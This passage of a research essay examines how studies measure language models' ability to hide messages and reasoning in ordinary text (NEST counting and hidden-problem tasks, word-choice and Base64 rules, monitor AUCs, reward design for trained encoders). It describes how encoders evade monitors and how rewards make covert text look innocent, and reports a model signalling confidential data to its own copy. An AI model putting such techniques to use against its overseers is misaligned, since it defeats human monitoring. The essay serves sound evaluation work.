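Karpov tested far more models, 34 from six families, on what the NEST study calls a steganographic counting task. The encoder gets one of five everyday cover questions, such as whether it is okay to eat sushi with chicken. It also gets a number sequence to hide, such as 1 to 8, and a table that assigns a letter to each digit. The first letter of each sentence stands for the next digit. The tests covered ten sequence lengths between 4 and 50 digits, with more than ten thousand trials in total.

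NEST has four scorers, which also serve its experiments on hidden problem-solving.

| Scorer | Has access to | Decides |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding program | the text and the correct hidden string | how closely the extracted letters match the string |
| Hidden-task program | the encoder's hidden answer and the correct one | whether the hidden answer is right |
| Monitor (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | the text and the cover question | whether the text openly works on another problem or seems to contain a code |
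| Translator (a language model) | the text and the encoding instructions | whether the encoder tried to hide anything, whether it refused, and what the message was |

None of them decides whether the text is a good answer to the cover question.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest accuracy on short sequences. The table gives the average share of numbers it encoded correctly and the share of trials in which it got the whole sequence right. The last column, which is not from the study, gives the largest payload that sequences of each length can carry, assuming that the numbers rise by a constant step and all have the same number of digits.

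| Digits to hide | Numbers correct | Whole sequence correct | Largest possible payload (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 54% | 12.0 |
| 8 | 79% | 54% | 10.4 |
| 16 | 29% | 0% | 9.1 |
| 26 | 19% | 0% | 8.2 |
| 50 | 12% | 0% | 7.0 |

Accuracy falls steeply as the encoded sequence gets longer, but the payload in bits shrinks. Fifty digits make 25 two-digit numbers, and only 126 rising sequences of 25 two-digit numbers have a constant step. A decoder that knew the format could therefore identify the sequence from 7 bits, whereas fifty random digits would carry 166 bits. The sweep varies the encoded length, meaning the number of sentences that have to start with a particular letter. That suits its purpose, since Karpov designed the task to check whether a model can count in secret at all before asking it to reason in secret, but the sweep can't support a claim about capacity.

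The mix of one-digit and two-digit numbers also changes along the sweep. A rising sequence of one-digit numbers has at most ten members, so the trials with 16, 26 and 50 digits must have used two-digit numbers, while the shorter trials mixed the two kinds. On one-digit sequences alone, Claude Opus 4.5 got everything right in 77% of trials with four digits and 100% with eight. Karpov concludes that multi-digit numbers cause most of the decline. The perfect score covers very few sequences, though, because a rising sequence of eight one-digit numbers can only start at 0, 1 or 2.

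Another possible explanation for much of the curve beyond that point is that the model wrote five or six correct sentences and then stopped. It got two or three two-digit numbers right however many it had to hide (29% of 8 is 2.3, 19% of 13 is 2.5, and 12% of 25 is 3). The averages don't show which numbers were right, so this is a guess, but it fits the study's error analysis. The most common failure for most models was to get both the number of sentences and the letters wrong. Reporting the sentence count at each size would show whether the model stopped early.

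Refusals complicate comparisons between models. Averaged over all lengths, accuracy rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 55% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-4.1 reached 31%, more than the newer GPT-5 models, which refused more often. GPT-5.2 refused in about 55% of its trials, and in 6 of 644 it refused and then encoded part of the sequence. A low score can therefore reflect refusals rather than inability, so a sweep needs a separate column for refusals.

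### Solving a hidden problem as well

In the counting task, the payload is almost explicit in the prompt, but in NEST's harder experiment the model has to work it out. The encoder answers a question from HH-RLHF while secretly solving one of four kinds of problem (arithmetic, long addition, an equation or a maze), and it has to encode its reasoning in the visible answer. Karpov tested five models on 50 problems of each kind, but excluded mazes for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 because no maze difficulty suited them. This left 18 combinations of model and problem type.

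Four baselines show how well a model does on the hidden problems without hiding anything:

- It gives the answer at once.
- It reasons openly, step by step.
- It writes 400 dots and then the answer, which gives it extra computation but no place to reason in words.
- It does both tasks in the open.

The last of these is the natural control for the added difficulty of doing two tasks at once, but the breakdown by model and task covers only the other three.

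For each model, Karpov looked for a difficulty at which the model solved about 90% of the problems with open reasoning and about 30% when it answered immediately, then kept the problems that it had solved only with open reasoning. A trial counted as a success only if the hidden answer was right, the monitor flagged nothing, and the immediate answer and the dots both failed on the same problem. The success rate was at most 11% in all 18 combinations and zero in most. With open reasoning, the models had solved at least 92% of the problems in 17 of the 18 combinations.

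Every model succeeded more often with dots than with hidden reasoning. Among the problems where only one method succeeded, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 with dots and none with hidden reasoning. The gap was smallest for GPT-5.4-mini, which solved 14 with dots and 11 with hidden reasoning. The models that solved a fair share of the hidden problems were mostly caught. Results changed little in an easier version without the letter table, so remembering the table was not what limited the models.

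The composite can err in both directions. It gives no credit for hidden reasoning on a problem that also happened to be solved with the dots. It also doesn't require the text to encode anything. The encoder writes its hidden answer on a marked last line, which a program removes before the monitor reads the text, so a model could succeed by working out the answer without encoding any steps. Most combinations scored zero, so neither error could change the conclusion much. An earlier version of the experiment supports the same conclusion. In 83 trials with five other models, Karpov found no case in which a model both solved the problem and encoded its solution.

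These results cover only prompted models and one encoding rule. They don't form a payload curve, because each model was tested at one difficulty level for each kind of problem.

### What an ungraded cover answer hides

The counting results form a curve, but it leaves out how well the model answered the cover question. Suppose one encoder has to hide fifty digits but answers the coffee question in six useful sentences and stops. Another writes fifty sentences of padding and gets most of the letters wrong. Both could score about 12%, but the person who asked about coffee would much prefer the six sentences. Without a grade for the answer, we can't tell whether accuracy fell because the model couldn't encode more or because it put the quality of the answer first.

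The high scores are just as hard to interpret. The study's printed example, an eight-sentence answer about coffee, reads well, but one example doesn't show the average quality. The task also made it easier to write well, because the table used ten letters that together begin more than half of English words and left out X and Q.

The study has no condition without a payload for the counting task either, which weakens its results on suspicion. For three leading models, at least 88% of the texts passed the monitor, and for Claude Opus 4.5 on one-digit sequences more than 99% did. These rates could reflect a lenient monitor, since one that never flags anything would pass every text. Answers to the same five questions with nothing to hide would have shown how often this monitor raises false alarms. The study also groups these results by the number of digits in each number rather than the length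 of the sequence, so they don't show whether longer payloads look more suspicious. Karpov released the cover questions and the sequences, so another group could add the payload-free answers and a quality judge with fairly little work.

### From two positions to five

Tailor and colleagues varied the payload more directly in extra runs. They used the rule that hides one bit in each word choice and varied the number of choices from two to five, with 400 answers per setting. The payload therefore ranges from 2 to 5 bits if the bit strings are equally likely.

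In each cell below, the first figure is ordinary recovery. The second is a stricter rate that also requires every word choice to follow the rule and the text not to show the payload openly. This stricter rate is not a joint success rate in the sense used above, because it doesn't include the overseer's verdict or cover quality.

| Payload (bits) | Blind guessing | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3-4B | Llama3.2-3B |
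|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 83.8% / 73.3% | 91.7% / 54.5% | 22.8% / 0.5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 81.8% / 68.2% | 93.5% / 49.2% | 15.0% / 0.7% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 75.7% / 56.5% | 90.7% / 38.3% | 7.0% / 0.7% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 75.7% / 55.5% | 89.5% / 39.0% | 4.3% / 0.0% |

Llama3.2-3B's recovery stays close to the guessing rate at every payload size, so the model had almost no ability to lose, even though it seems to get worse as the payload grows. For any sweep that starts with very small payloads, the results should include the guessing rate.

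Qwen3-4B has the opposite problem. Recovery stays near 90% while the stricter rate falls from 54.5% to 39.0%. In about half of the five-bit trials, the decoder named the right payload even though the text did not fully follow the rule. The payload evidently got through in some other way, but the experiment doesn't show how. The recovery curve is therefore better for estimating how much information could leak, while the stricter curve is better for judging whether a model can carry out the rule.

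For GPT-5.4-mini, the stricter rate gives 1.5, 2.0, 2.3 and 2.8 delivered bits at the four payload sizes. The number of delivered bits is still rising at the largest size, so the sweep stopped before the peak.

They also varied a rule that places given keywords in successive sentences, from two keywords to four. GPT-5.4-mini's stricter rate fell from 73.3% with two keywords to 55.7% with three and 45.0% with four. The word-choice rule starts at the same rate. If each position succeeded independently and equally often, a rate of 73.3% for two positions would imply 62.8% for three and 53.7% for four. The rates for word choices were higher than this, and the rates for keywords were lower. Apparently, adding a keyword makes the others harder to place, while adding a word choice doesn't. Comparing results with the independent case helps separate the added difficulty of a larger payload from the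 effect of having more positions where the model can fail.

Qwen3-4B did much worse with the keywords, and its recovery rate fell from 45.8% with two to 10.7% with four. Converting these figures into bits requires knowing how many keywords there were to choose from.

Tailor and colleagues again drew the prompts separately, so small reversals, such as the slight rise in Qwen3-4B's recovery when the payload grows from two bits to three, may be due to differences in the prompts. They don't report suspicion or cover quality by payload size for these runs, and no run has a payload of zero bits.

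### Maths covers and newer models

A maths cover task makes one part of the quality curve easy to measure. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates how long a task leading models can complete without first reasoning in writing, includes 1,200 trials in which a model hides 1, 2, 3 or 5 random bits in its solution to a maths problem, using a rule given in the prompt. The main score is the share of bits that a receiving model reads correctly. The test also records whether the maths was right and whether a monitor flagged the text, but neither affects the score, so the model hiding the bits could get every problem wrong and still get a perfect score.

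Scoring each bit separately is convenient because guessing gets 50% at every payload size, but it makes larger payloads look easier than they are. If a model gets each bit right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, messages arrive intact 81% of the time with 2 bits and 59% with 5.

Rufail, Dash and colleagues (2026) reported maths accuracy by payload in *Synchronized Logit Steering*. A small model's accuracy was 73% with no hidden message and 57% at the largest payload, though it did not fall steadily in between.

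Combining such results into one longer curve would be a mistake. Yan and colleagues found that studies of hidden text differ widely in their prompts, language models, detection tests and other measures, so a difference between two studies' figures may have nothing to do with payload size.

The published curves also don't cover the newest models. In *Despite Instructions* (September 2026), Dineen, Ren and colleagues found that a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could signal confidential information to another copy of itself through accurate messages about a shared task. Neither NEST nor the position experiments report results for GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra or Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 or any later model. The newest models in NEST's hidden-problem experiment were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7 refused the preliminary encoding test, so its ability is unknown. NEST also leaves out the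 Gemini models because Karpov required models whose private reasoning the experimenter could reliably switch off.

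## How loose cover requirements inflate results

The decoders in the main experiment by Tailor and colleagues recovered the payload from 4,821 of 7,200 answers, or 67%. This is a fair measure of how often a phrase got from one model to another but a poor measure of how often a model hid one, because recoveries were counted regardless of how the answer looked or whether it was useful as an answer. The study's detailed results show several ways in which a recovery can fall short of a hidden message.

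### Codes in plain sight

Under the Base64 rule, GPT-5.4-mini's payload was recovered from 330 of 400 answers, and the checking program found the literal Base64 string in 329. In Base64, NOON becomes Tk9PTg==, so a noodle review that ended "quote Tk9PTg== for a free drink" would count as a success. At least 259 answers must be in both counts. In the larger run with six models, which reports the overlap directly, 82.5% of this model's answers under this rule led to a recovery, and 82.0% both led to a recovery and contained the string.

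A literal Base64 string conceals very little. Tailor and colleagues gave 87 texts containing such strings to three decoders from different companies, which read 86, 87 and 87 of the phrases. The decoders knew the rule, which an overseer might not, but many programmers recognise Base64 on sight.

Three of the other rules also produce odd-looking text if the encoder follows them literally. Two replace each character with hexadecimal or binary digits, and the third swaps each letter for another, which turns "serene lakes" into "nzlzsz rmyzn". Only the two first-letter rules avoid this. The table, calculated from the study's counts, compares recovery on all six rules with recovery on those two alone.

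| Model | Recovery, all six rules | Recovery, two first-letter rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 53% | 35% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 59% | 76% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 89% | 97% |

Although GPT-5.4-mini scores nearly as high as Claude-Haiku-4.5 across all six rules, it recovers fewer than half as many phrases on the first-letter rules. Its short answers explain part of that low result, but its overall score depended heavily on rules that let it print a code.

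An experimenter can catch this with a program that searches every answer for strings in common codes. A more general check uses the Sentinel from Anwar and colleagues, a reader who doesn't know the encoding rule. If a model as capable as the decoder can extract the payload without the rule, the text fails the check. Experimenters should also run both checks on the payload-free baseline, because some channels carry encoded strings anyway. A Base64 string in a long web address is normal, so an overseer who flagged every one would raise many false alarms.

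### Answers that state the payload

Llama3.1-8B, one of the small models in the six-model run, had a recovery rate of 9.3% over 3,200 answers. Answers that openly stated the payload accounted for 6.8 percentage points of that rate, leaving 2.5 points that might count as hiding. For the smaller Llama3.2-3B, such answers accounted for 4.2 of 5.4 points.

Comparing recovery with how often the model followed the rule shows the pattern. Under the Base64 rule, Llama3.1-8B never produced an answer that decoded to the right phrase, yet its recovery rate was 5.5%, nearly all of it from answers with the phrase written out. Qwen3-4B did much better overall, but under the binary rule, answers that openly stated the phrase accounted for 25.3 percentage points of its 33.0% recovery rate.

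Stronger models rarely disclosed the phrase openly. In the main experiment, which used only the three commercial models, 14 of the 4,821 recovered phrases appeared openly in the text. Disclosure therefore matters most in comparisons that include small models, where it can account for almost the whole score and make a model that can't encode messages look mediocre at it.

Searching each text for its payload takes little effort, but the search can easily be too narrow. Tailor and colleagues required the complete phrase as consecutive words, ignoring case and punctuation. "Red-FOX" counts as stating "red fox", but "red quick fox" does not. A text that reversed the words or replaced one with an obvious synonym would not count either. Their figures are therefore minimums, and the reader without the rule is a useful second check here too.

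### Answers spoiled by the payload

Gemini-3.5-Flash handled the binary rule differently. None of its 400 answers contained the phrase as a literal string of zeros and ones, but its decoder recovered the phrase from 331 of them. One of these, the sports-league answer, encodes "serene lakes" in the lengths of its 96 words. An even length stands for 0 and an odd length for 1, so every eight words encode one character.

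The prose is badly degraded. The answer opens "That old union was soon made the first league set out then", and later mentions an event "with its great size now seen for their huge gains". A reader wouldn't learn when the league began or who played in it.

A monitor detected texts of this kind easily, with an AUC of 0.98 (95% interval 0.962 to 0.994). Its AUC was only 0.72 (0.675 to 0.763) for texts that carried their phrases in another pattern. A single recovery rate does not show this difference, because the texts in both groups carried their phrases.

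An AUC doesn't give the share of texts that would get past an overseer, though. To measure that share, the experimenter has to pick a threshold, such as the suspicion score that flags 5% of payload-free answers, and count the stegotexts that score below it. Tailor and colleagues also did not grade the answers, so nobody can tell how many of the 331 recoveries came from spoiled answers until a quality judge reads them alongside the prompts.

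GPT-5.4-mini's visible strings and Gemini-3.5-Flash's mangled prose both meet the same demand, so a designer who bans only visible strings may get more mangled prose.

### Decoders that fill in the gaps

A decoder can also name the right payload when the text doesn't quite contain it. Tailor and colleagues found this by editing stegotexts that Gemini-3.5-Flash had decoded correctly. Some edits changed the wording but kept the payload, some changed a single character of the payload, and some replaced it with a new phrase. A program confirmed what each edited text encoded, and the decoder got its usual instructions.

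| Edit to the payload | Edits tested | Decoder returned the original | Decoder returned the edited phrase | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the wording | 60 | 59 | not applicable | 1 |
| Whole phrase replaced | 49 | 0 | 48 | 1 |
| One character changed | 58 | 44 | 4 | 10 |

The decoder followed 48 of 49 phrase replacements, which it could not have done by guessing from the prompt, so it was reading the text. When only one character was changed, though, it usually returned the original phrase. For example, it still answered "media molds us" after the encoded phrase was changed to "meeia molds us". In another case, "ocean trash" was changed to "pcean trash", and the decoder answered "pecan trash".

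Spelling correction would explain these two cases but not all of them, since the decoder returned "tolar is clean" and "mbrs beckons" exactly as encoded. Tailor and colleagues did not determine the cause or separate the size of an edit from how plausible the edited phrase looked.

Whether this counts as inflation depends on the claim. People can read through typing errors, and a secret that arrives with one wrong letter has still leaked. But a recovery doesn't prove that the encoder placed every letter, and it overstates capacity if the decoder supplied letters that the text didn't contain. Under the two first-letter rules, 294 of 2,400 answers did not have every letter in place but still led to a recovery. Under the every-other-sentence rule, Gemini-3.5-Flash recovered the phrase from 56 of the 62 answers in which it had misplaced letters. GPT-5.4-mini recovered it from 18 of 383 such answers,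 most of which were too short to hold the phrase.

Random letters would reduce the problem, since a decoder can't correct the spelling of QRRQ. If the payload has to be a real phrase, a test can include one-character variants of it and report how often the decoder reproduces them exactly.

### Payload-free controls for the decoder

In the main experiment, 946 recoveries remain unexplained. The phrase wasn't stated openly, and none of the study's search procedures could reconstruct it from the text. The encoder may have used a pattern that nobody searched for, or the decoder may have completed a partial one. To find out how much a decoder can do without the hidden content, the experimenter can run it under three more conditions:

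- **No text.** The decoder gets the cover prompt, the encoding rule and the description of the payload, and has to name a phrase.
- **A payload-free answer.** It also gets an ordinary answer to the same prompt.
- **A swapped stegotext.** It gets an answer to the same prompt that carries a different payload.

In each condition, the score is how often the decoder names the payload drawn for the original trial. A decoder that succeeds with no text is guessing from the prompt or from common phrases. If it does better with a payload-free answer than with no text, the topic provides clues to the payload. Suppose the decoder recovers 80% of payloads from the real stegotexts and 12% from payload-free answers. The hidden content then accounts for 68 points, and a paper should report both percentages together.

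The clearest example of why swapping messages is useful comes from a related field. *Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which one language model passes its internal states to another to help it answer questions. These messages aren't hidden, but researchers still need to check whether the receiver uses them. In one existing system, messages raised the receiver's accuracy on a set of science questions by 15.44 points. Replacing each message with one about an unrelated question changed the result by only 0.42 points, so almost all of the gain came from the trained connection between the models, regardless of what passed through it.

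In the system that Wu and colleagues built to fix this, the receiver got 78.04% of general-knowledge questions right with the correct message, 36.40% with a swapped one and 37.45% with none. Ideally, a hidden-message test produces this pattern, with a high score for the correct message and low, similar scores for a swapped message and no message.

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) rejected a simple swap, in which the listener received a message from another round of the same game, because that message referred to other prices and events and made no sense in its new place. A single swap also gave a noisy estimate, because the result depended on which message was drawn. Avoiding both problems in a cover task means swapping only between answers to the same prompt and averaging over several payloads.

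Programs that extract payloads need a control as well. Tailor and colleagues ran theirs with mismatched phrases and found no false matches. Karpov instead calculated how often matches would occur by chance. With ten letters standing for the ten digits, an ordinary sentence would start with the required letter about 6% of the time, and four sentences in a row would match in about one in 100,000 answers. Chance can't explain the model's successes at that rate, though it would matter for a payload of one or two digits.

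### The best of many

Suppose an encoder has a true joint success rate of 30% on each of ten cover tasks, and the experimenter tests 50 texts per task. The ten measured rates will scatter around 30%, with a standard error of about 6.5 points, and the highest will be about 40% on average. A paper that reported only that task would overstate the encoder's ability by about a third, even though its numbers were accurate.

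Loose cover requirements can inflate results without any bad faith. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined published scores for models that turn text into numerical representations, and found that most were above the same model's median score across a range of reasonable prompts. The paper calls the practice "prompt hacking" and points out that a developer may simply report whichever prompt worked best during development. Someone who has tried noodle reviews, travel advice and birthday poems as cover tasks could likewise report whichever worked best.

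The number of tries also affects the result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated companies that privately test several variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and publish only the best. With 20 variants whose scores averaged 1,200, the best scored about 50 points higher than a single submission would have.

If an encoder succeeds on 10% of its attempts, then in ten independent attempts at the same text it will succeed at least once 65% of the time. Reporting the 65% figure is legitimate if the encoder can pick the successful attempt itself before sending anything, and if the report says that it had ten tries. The figure is misleading if the experimenter picked the attempt after seeing the overseer's verdict, which a real encoder wouldn't have.

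Experimenters can deal with most of this inflation by publishing the result for every cover task and using new prompts to repeat any result they selected as the best.

Leaving out failed trials is another form of selection. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of whether models can report on their own internal processing, reports an estimate of 0.022 when unreadable answers are dropped and −0.061 when they are counted as failures. The estimates differ because one experimental condition produced more unreadable answers than the other. Hidden-message tests can be distorted in the same way, since larger payloads tend to produce more broken or missing answers. Tailor and colleagues counted missing decoder results in their denominators, but only ten of the 7,200 were missing, so this hardly affected their results.

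### Why separate pass rates mislead

A careful study might measure recovery, suspicion and cover quality, and report each as a percentage. Readers will then be tempted to combine the percentages in their heads, and it can't be done. Say that the decoder recovers the payload from 320 of 400 texts and that 200 texts are good enough as answers. The 80 unrecovered texts include at most 80 of the good ones, so at least 120 texts pass both checks, and at most 200 do. Joint success lies anywhere from 30% to 50%. In general, if shares $p$ and $q$ pass two checks,

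$$\max(0,\;p+q-1)\;\le\;\text{joint success}\;\le\;\min(p,q).$$

If recovery and quality are both 50%, the share of answers that are good and also carry a recoverable payload could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. The two percentages would be the same whether every good answer carried its payload or none did.

Multiplying the rates assumes that the checks are independent, which there is good reason to doubt in cover tasks. When an encoder sacrifices the answer for the payload, or the payload for the answer, joint success tends to fall below the product of the rates. Easy prompts tend to raise joint success because they make both jobs easier.

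The six-model run contains both kinds of case when the second check is whether the answer follows the rule. Under the rule that places keywords in successive sentences, GPT-5.4-mini had a recovery rate of 81% and followed the rule completely in 50% of its answers. Given those figures, the share of answers that passed both checks could be anywhere from about 30% to 50%, and it was 45%. Llama3.1-8B followed the every-sentence rule in 21% of its answers and had a recovery rate of 3%. Excluding answers that stated the phrase, none passed both checks.

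Suspicion scores can mislead in the same way. Under the every-other-sentence rule, the AUC was 0.25 for both GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-Flash, so the monitor usually rated their stegotexts *less* suspicious than ordinary answers. GPT-5.4-mini's mean suspicion score was 0.53, against 2.03 for its ordinary answers. But an answer can more easily look innocent when it carries no payload, and GPT-5.4-mini's recovery rate was 9%, compared with 95% for Gemini-3.5-Flash.

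The solution is to apply every check to the same text, as NEST's composite score does for hidden problems. The table shows an example with an invented set of 400 texts.

| Check | Texts that pass this check | Texts that pass it and all those above |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder names the payload | 320 | 320 |
| Text doesn't state the payload | 372 | 296 |
| Reader without the rule can't extract it | 280 | 208 |
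| Overseer doesn't flag the text | 250 | 160 |
| Answer is good enough for the user | 200 | 96 |

The recovery rate is 80%, but the joint success rate is 24%. Readers can't calculate the joint rate from the five rates in the middle column, which are consistent with any value from 0 to 50%. Multiplying them gives 16%, which is too low.

The order of the checks doesn't affect the final count, but it does affect how many texts each check removes. The quality check removes only 64 texts here because it comes last, and it would have removed 200 if it had come first. So the drop from one row to the next doesn't show which fault is most common.

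Ordinary answers should also go through the last two checks. If the overseer flags 5% of them and the judge finds 15% inadequate, even a perfect encoder that wrote exactly like the baseline would fail on 15% to 20% of texts, so the 24% should be compared with a maximum of 80% to 85%.

### When a strict cover hides ability

The evidence so far favors strict cover requirements, but a strict test can underestimate a model's ability. For example, GPT-5.4-mini scored low under the every-other-sentence rule mostly because its answers were short. If a test limits answers to four sentences, a model's failure to hide eleven letters is a result of that limit and doesn't show that the model is unable to hide them.

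All-or-nothing scoring has a similar effect. Under the every-sentence rule, GPT-5.4-mini got every letter right in only about half of its answers, but it got 78% of the letters right on average. In the four-choice test, Qwen3-4B made 80% of its word choices correctly but got all four right in only 39% of answers. A model that conveys most of a payload may need only a little redundancy or a slightly better prompt to convey all of it.

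A weak decoder can also obscure what the encoder did. In 168 answers, the checking program could reconstruct the phrase but the decoder could not. Tailor and colleagues also gave 72 texts by Gemini-3.5-Flash to Claude-Haiku-4.5, which recovered five phrases under its usual instructions and 57 once they explained how to read the texts. The first result alone would have made the texts seem nearly harmless with that decoder.

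Refusals are harder to interpret. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, warns that a refusal rate alone can understate risk, since a model may refuse most requests and still produce usable content on the few it answers. Suppose a model refuses 220 of 400 trials and succeeds in 90 of the other 180. Its joint success rate is 22.5% of all trials and 50% of those it attempted. A report should give both rates, because the first measures how often the model succeeds when asked and the second is closer to how often it can succeed, though the trials it accepted may have been easier.

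The choice of encoding rule can also hide a model's ability. Karpov tried five ways of carrying a payload, kept the one that nearly every model could manage, and didn't let the models invent their own. A low score under those conditions is weak evidence that a model couldn't do better under different ones.

### The case for letting the encoder choose

A loose design has merits for evaluators who want to know the worst that could happen. An AI system that passes on secrets could wait for a convenient moment, such as a request for a long, rambling story, so testing it on randomly drawn prompts would underestimate the danger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that tests meant to estimate the upper limit of risk should use models whose abilities aren't suppressed by safeguards, and should give them as much help as a motivated bad actor plausibly could. By that reasoning,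 the evaluator should let the encoder pick the topic, length and format.

A real encoder could choose a convenient task, but that doesn't justify dropping the checks, because it couldn't get a visible Base64 string past an attentive overseer. Counting such strings in a test overstates the danger, since ordinary supervision would catch them. A better argument for dropping a check is that nobody performs it in practice. If two programs exchange log files that no human reads, for example, a quality judge would impose a standard that the real channel lacks. Anyone who makes this argument has to name the channel and should take the baseline from its ordinary traffic.

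An encoder that sees the payload before choosing one of sixteen cover tasks can also convey 4 bits through the choice alone, even if its answer is ordinary. Either the encoder must choose before it sees the payload, or the experimenter must count the choice as part of the message and let the overseer see how the model chooses when there is no payload.

Searching for the worst case amounts to reporting the best of many attempts unless the evaluator states how many tasks the encoder or the experimenter tried and confirms the chosen one on new texts. Testing the same model on fixed tasks also helps show how much success depends on being able to choose the task. For example, joint success might be 60% on tasks the encoder chose and 24% on tasks drawn at random.

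| Design | Suitable for | Label for a success | Label for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cover requirement | checking that the models can use the encoding rule | payload transmitted, hiding not tested | rule not carried out with this prompt |
| Encoder chooses the task, all checks apply | worst-case estimates | highest joint success found, with the number of tasks tried and the help given | none found with this much effort |
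| Fixed tasks, all checks apply | estimates for ordinary use | joint success on these tasks at this payload size | not achieved under these limits, ability may be higher |

The worst-case result is labeled "highest found" because "upper bound" would overstate what the test shows. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating capability results as lower bounds, since an untried prompt or tool might get more out of the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that a model's performance can always be improved and that there is no clear point at which to stop trying. Removing safeguards and letting the encoder choose its task bring the measured figure closer to the true maximum, but the remaining gap is unknown.

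## Cover tasks when the encoder is trained

Prompting may leave much of a model's ability unused. Tailor and colleagues tested only prompted encoders and list trained ones as future work. To learn what a model could do with practice, an evaluator has to train it, and training changes what the cover task does.

A prompted encoder receives the cover requirement as an instruction and follows it with the writing habits it already has. In reinforcement learning, a program scores each text the encoder writes, and training makes high-scoring kinds of text more likely. The encoder can then neglect anything the score doesn't measure. Suppose the score rewards recovery of NOON and subtracts points for suspicion. The fluent review with the soft-playing pianist gets the full score, although the diner wrote in the notes that the music was too loud. A prompted model might occasionally invent a pianist,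 but training would make such inventions a habit if they helped the encoder find a sentence that starts with O.

Supervised fine-tuning uses no score. The model learns to imitate example texts that already carry payloads, so the cover requirement is only as strict as the selection of those examples. If nobody checked them against the diner's notes, the model learns here too to invent details that aren't in the notes, such as a pianist.

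### A price on quality or a floor under it

The simplest way to put the cover task into a reward is to add everything up:

$$J = B + wQ - \lambda F .$$

Here $B$ is the number of payload bits that the decoder recovers, $Q$ is cover quality from 0 to 10, and $F$ is 1 if the overseer flags the text and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses the weights $w$ and $\lambda$. The alternative is a hard floor, where the reward is $B$ if the text meets the quality margin and the overseer does not flag it, and 0 otherwise.

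The table compares the two on four invented reviews, with $w=2$ and $\lambda=10$. Ordinary reviews average 8.2 for quality and the margin is 0.5, so the floor is 7.7.

| Review | Bits recovered | Quality | Flagged | Weighted sum | Reward with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, nothing hidden | 0 | 8.2 | no | 16.4 | 0 |
| Good | 8 | 8.0 | no | 24 | 8 |
| Mediocre | 16 | 7.0 | no | 30 | 0 |
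| Ruined | 64 | 1.0 | yes | 56 | 0 |

The ruined review scores 32 higher on the weighted sum, even though the overseer caught it. With $w=2$, a point of quality counts as much as two bits, so the loss of seven points offsets only 14 of the encoder's 56 extra bits. The penalty for being caught offsets another 10.

Any weight $w$ between 8 and 40 would fix this particular list by putting the good review first. Below 8 the mediocre review beats it, and above 40 the encoder does best by hiding nothing. But this range depends on which reviews the encoder can find. If a ruined review could carry 512 bits, no weight would work, because the good review would need a weight above 70 to beat the ruined one and below 40 to beat the ordinary review, which hides nothing. A larger detection penalty helps only with damage that the overseer notices, so it would not help with the pianist.

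A floor has its own weaknesses. Quality above 7.7 earns no extra reward, so a trained encoder will probably drift down to about that level and stay there. The margin therefore has to be a loss that users would accept. Random errors by the judge also matter more than they do with a prompted encoder. If the judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a review that deserves 7.4 still passes 27% of the time, and training reinforces the reviews that pass. Consistent errors are worse, because the encoder will soon learn to exploit them, for example by writing long answers if the judge overrates them.

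The quality floor should also apply to each text, because an encoder can keep its average quality above 7.7 by writing 94 ordinary reviews and hiding the whole payload in six ruined ones.

The final test needs a floor, but the designer does not have to train with one. A floor gives the same zero to reviews that score 3 and 6, so an encoder that starts out badly gets no signal that it is improving. A weighted sum avoids this by giving the better review a higher reward. For the final test, the experimenter can report joint success on new prompts, using a judge and an overseer that had no part in the training.

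### What published rewards paid for

*Scales of AI Covert Communication*, a course project at MIT by Ding, Engels and Yang, shows how much the scales of the terms in a summed reward matter. An encoder had to hide a payload in a summary of *Moby-Dick*. The project used in-context reinforcement learning, in which the model's weights stay fixed. A model that proposed hiding strategies saw the rewards from earlier rounds and tried to improve on them. The reward for each exchange was a judge's score, a whole number from 1 to 10, minus 1 if an overseer flagged it.

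Under that reward, being flagged subtracts only one point, so a flagged exchange that scores 9 earns 8, more than an unflagged one that scores 7. The judge gave a single score for the quality of the summary and whether the secret arrived, so a 6 could mean a good summary with a lost secret or a poor summary with a delivered one. The success rate was 91% for a one-bit payload, where guessing gets 50%, and it fell as payloads grew. The published results don't separate summary quality from transmission success, so they don't show whether the summaries were good or bad when the success rate fell.

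Their design follows *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2024; published in conference proceedings in 2025), which used a candidate-screening task of the kind an employer might give to an AI system. The reward was similar, a task score minus a penalty for suspicion. According to Tailor and colleagues, Mathew's group produced steganographic collusion both through in-context learning and by training the model's weights. The group also tested passive and active countermeasures.

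A reward with a task term and a suspicion term can lead models to hide messages. Whether it also protects the visible answer depends on what the task term grades. In a screening task, if the task term grades the written assessment of a candidate, it measures cover quality. If it grades the hiring decision that follows, the encoder can earn the same score by secretly passing useful information to the decoder, so the task term rewards the hidden message. The task score can then be high even if the assessment would mislead any employer who read it. Anyone using a screening task as a cover task should have a judge compare each assessment with the candidate's application, and keep that score separate from any score for the decision.

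The same gap appears when the supervised text is a model's reasoning. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) rewarded a model for correct final answers and penalised certain strings in its reasoning, so the model could still express the same content in other ways.

Training can make the visible text look increasingly innocent when the reward includes a monitor. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026), a model learned to pass messages with near-perfect encoding accuracy within about a hundred training steps, although the reward included a monitor-based discount. Hiding a chain of reasoning was harder. On one set of tasks, accuracy was only 69% after 760 steps, while the cover had become "maximally inconspicuous", but on a packing problem the model reached 100% within about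 twenty steps.

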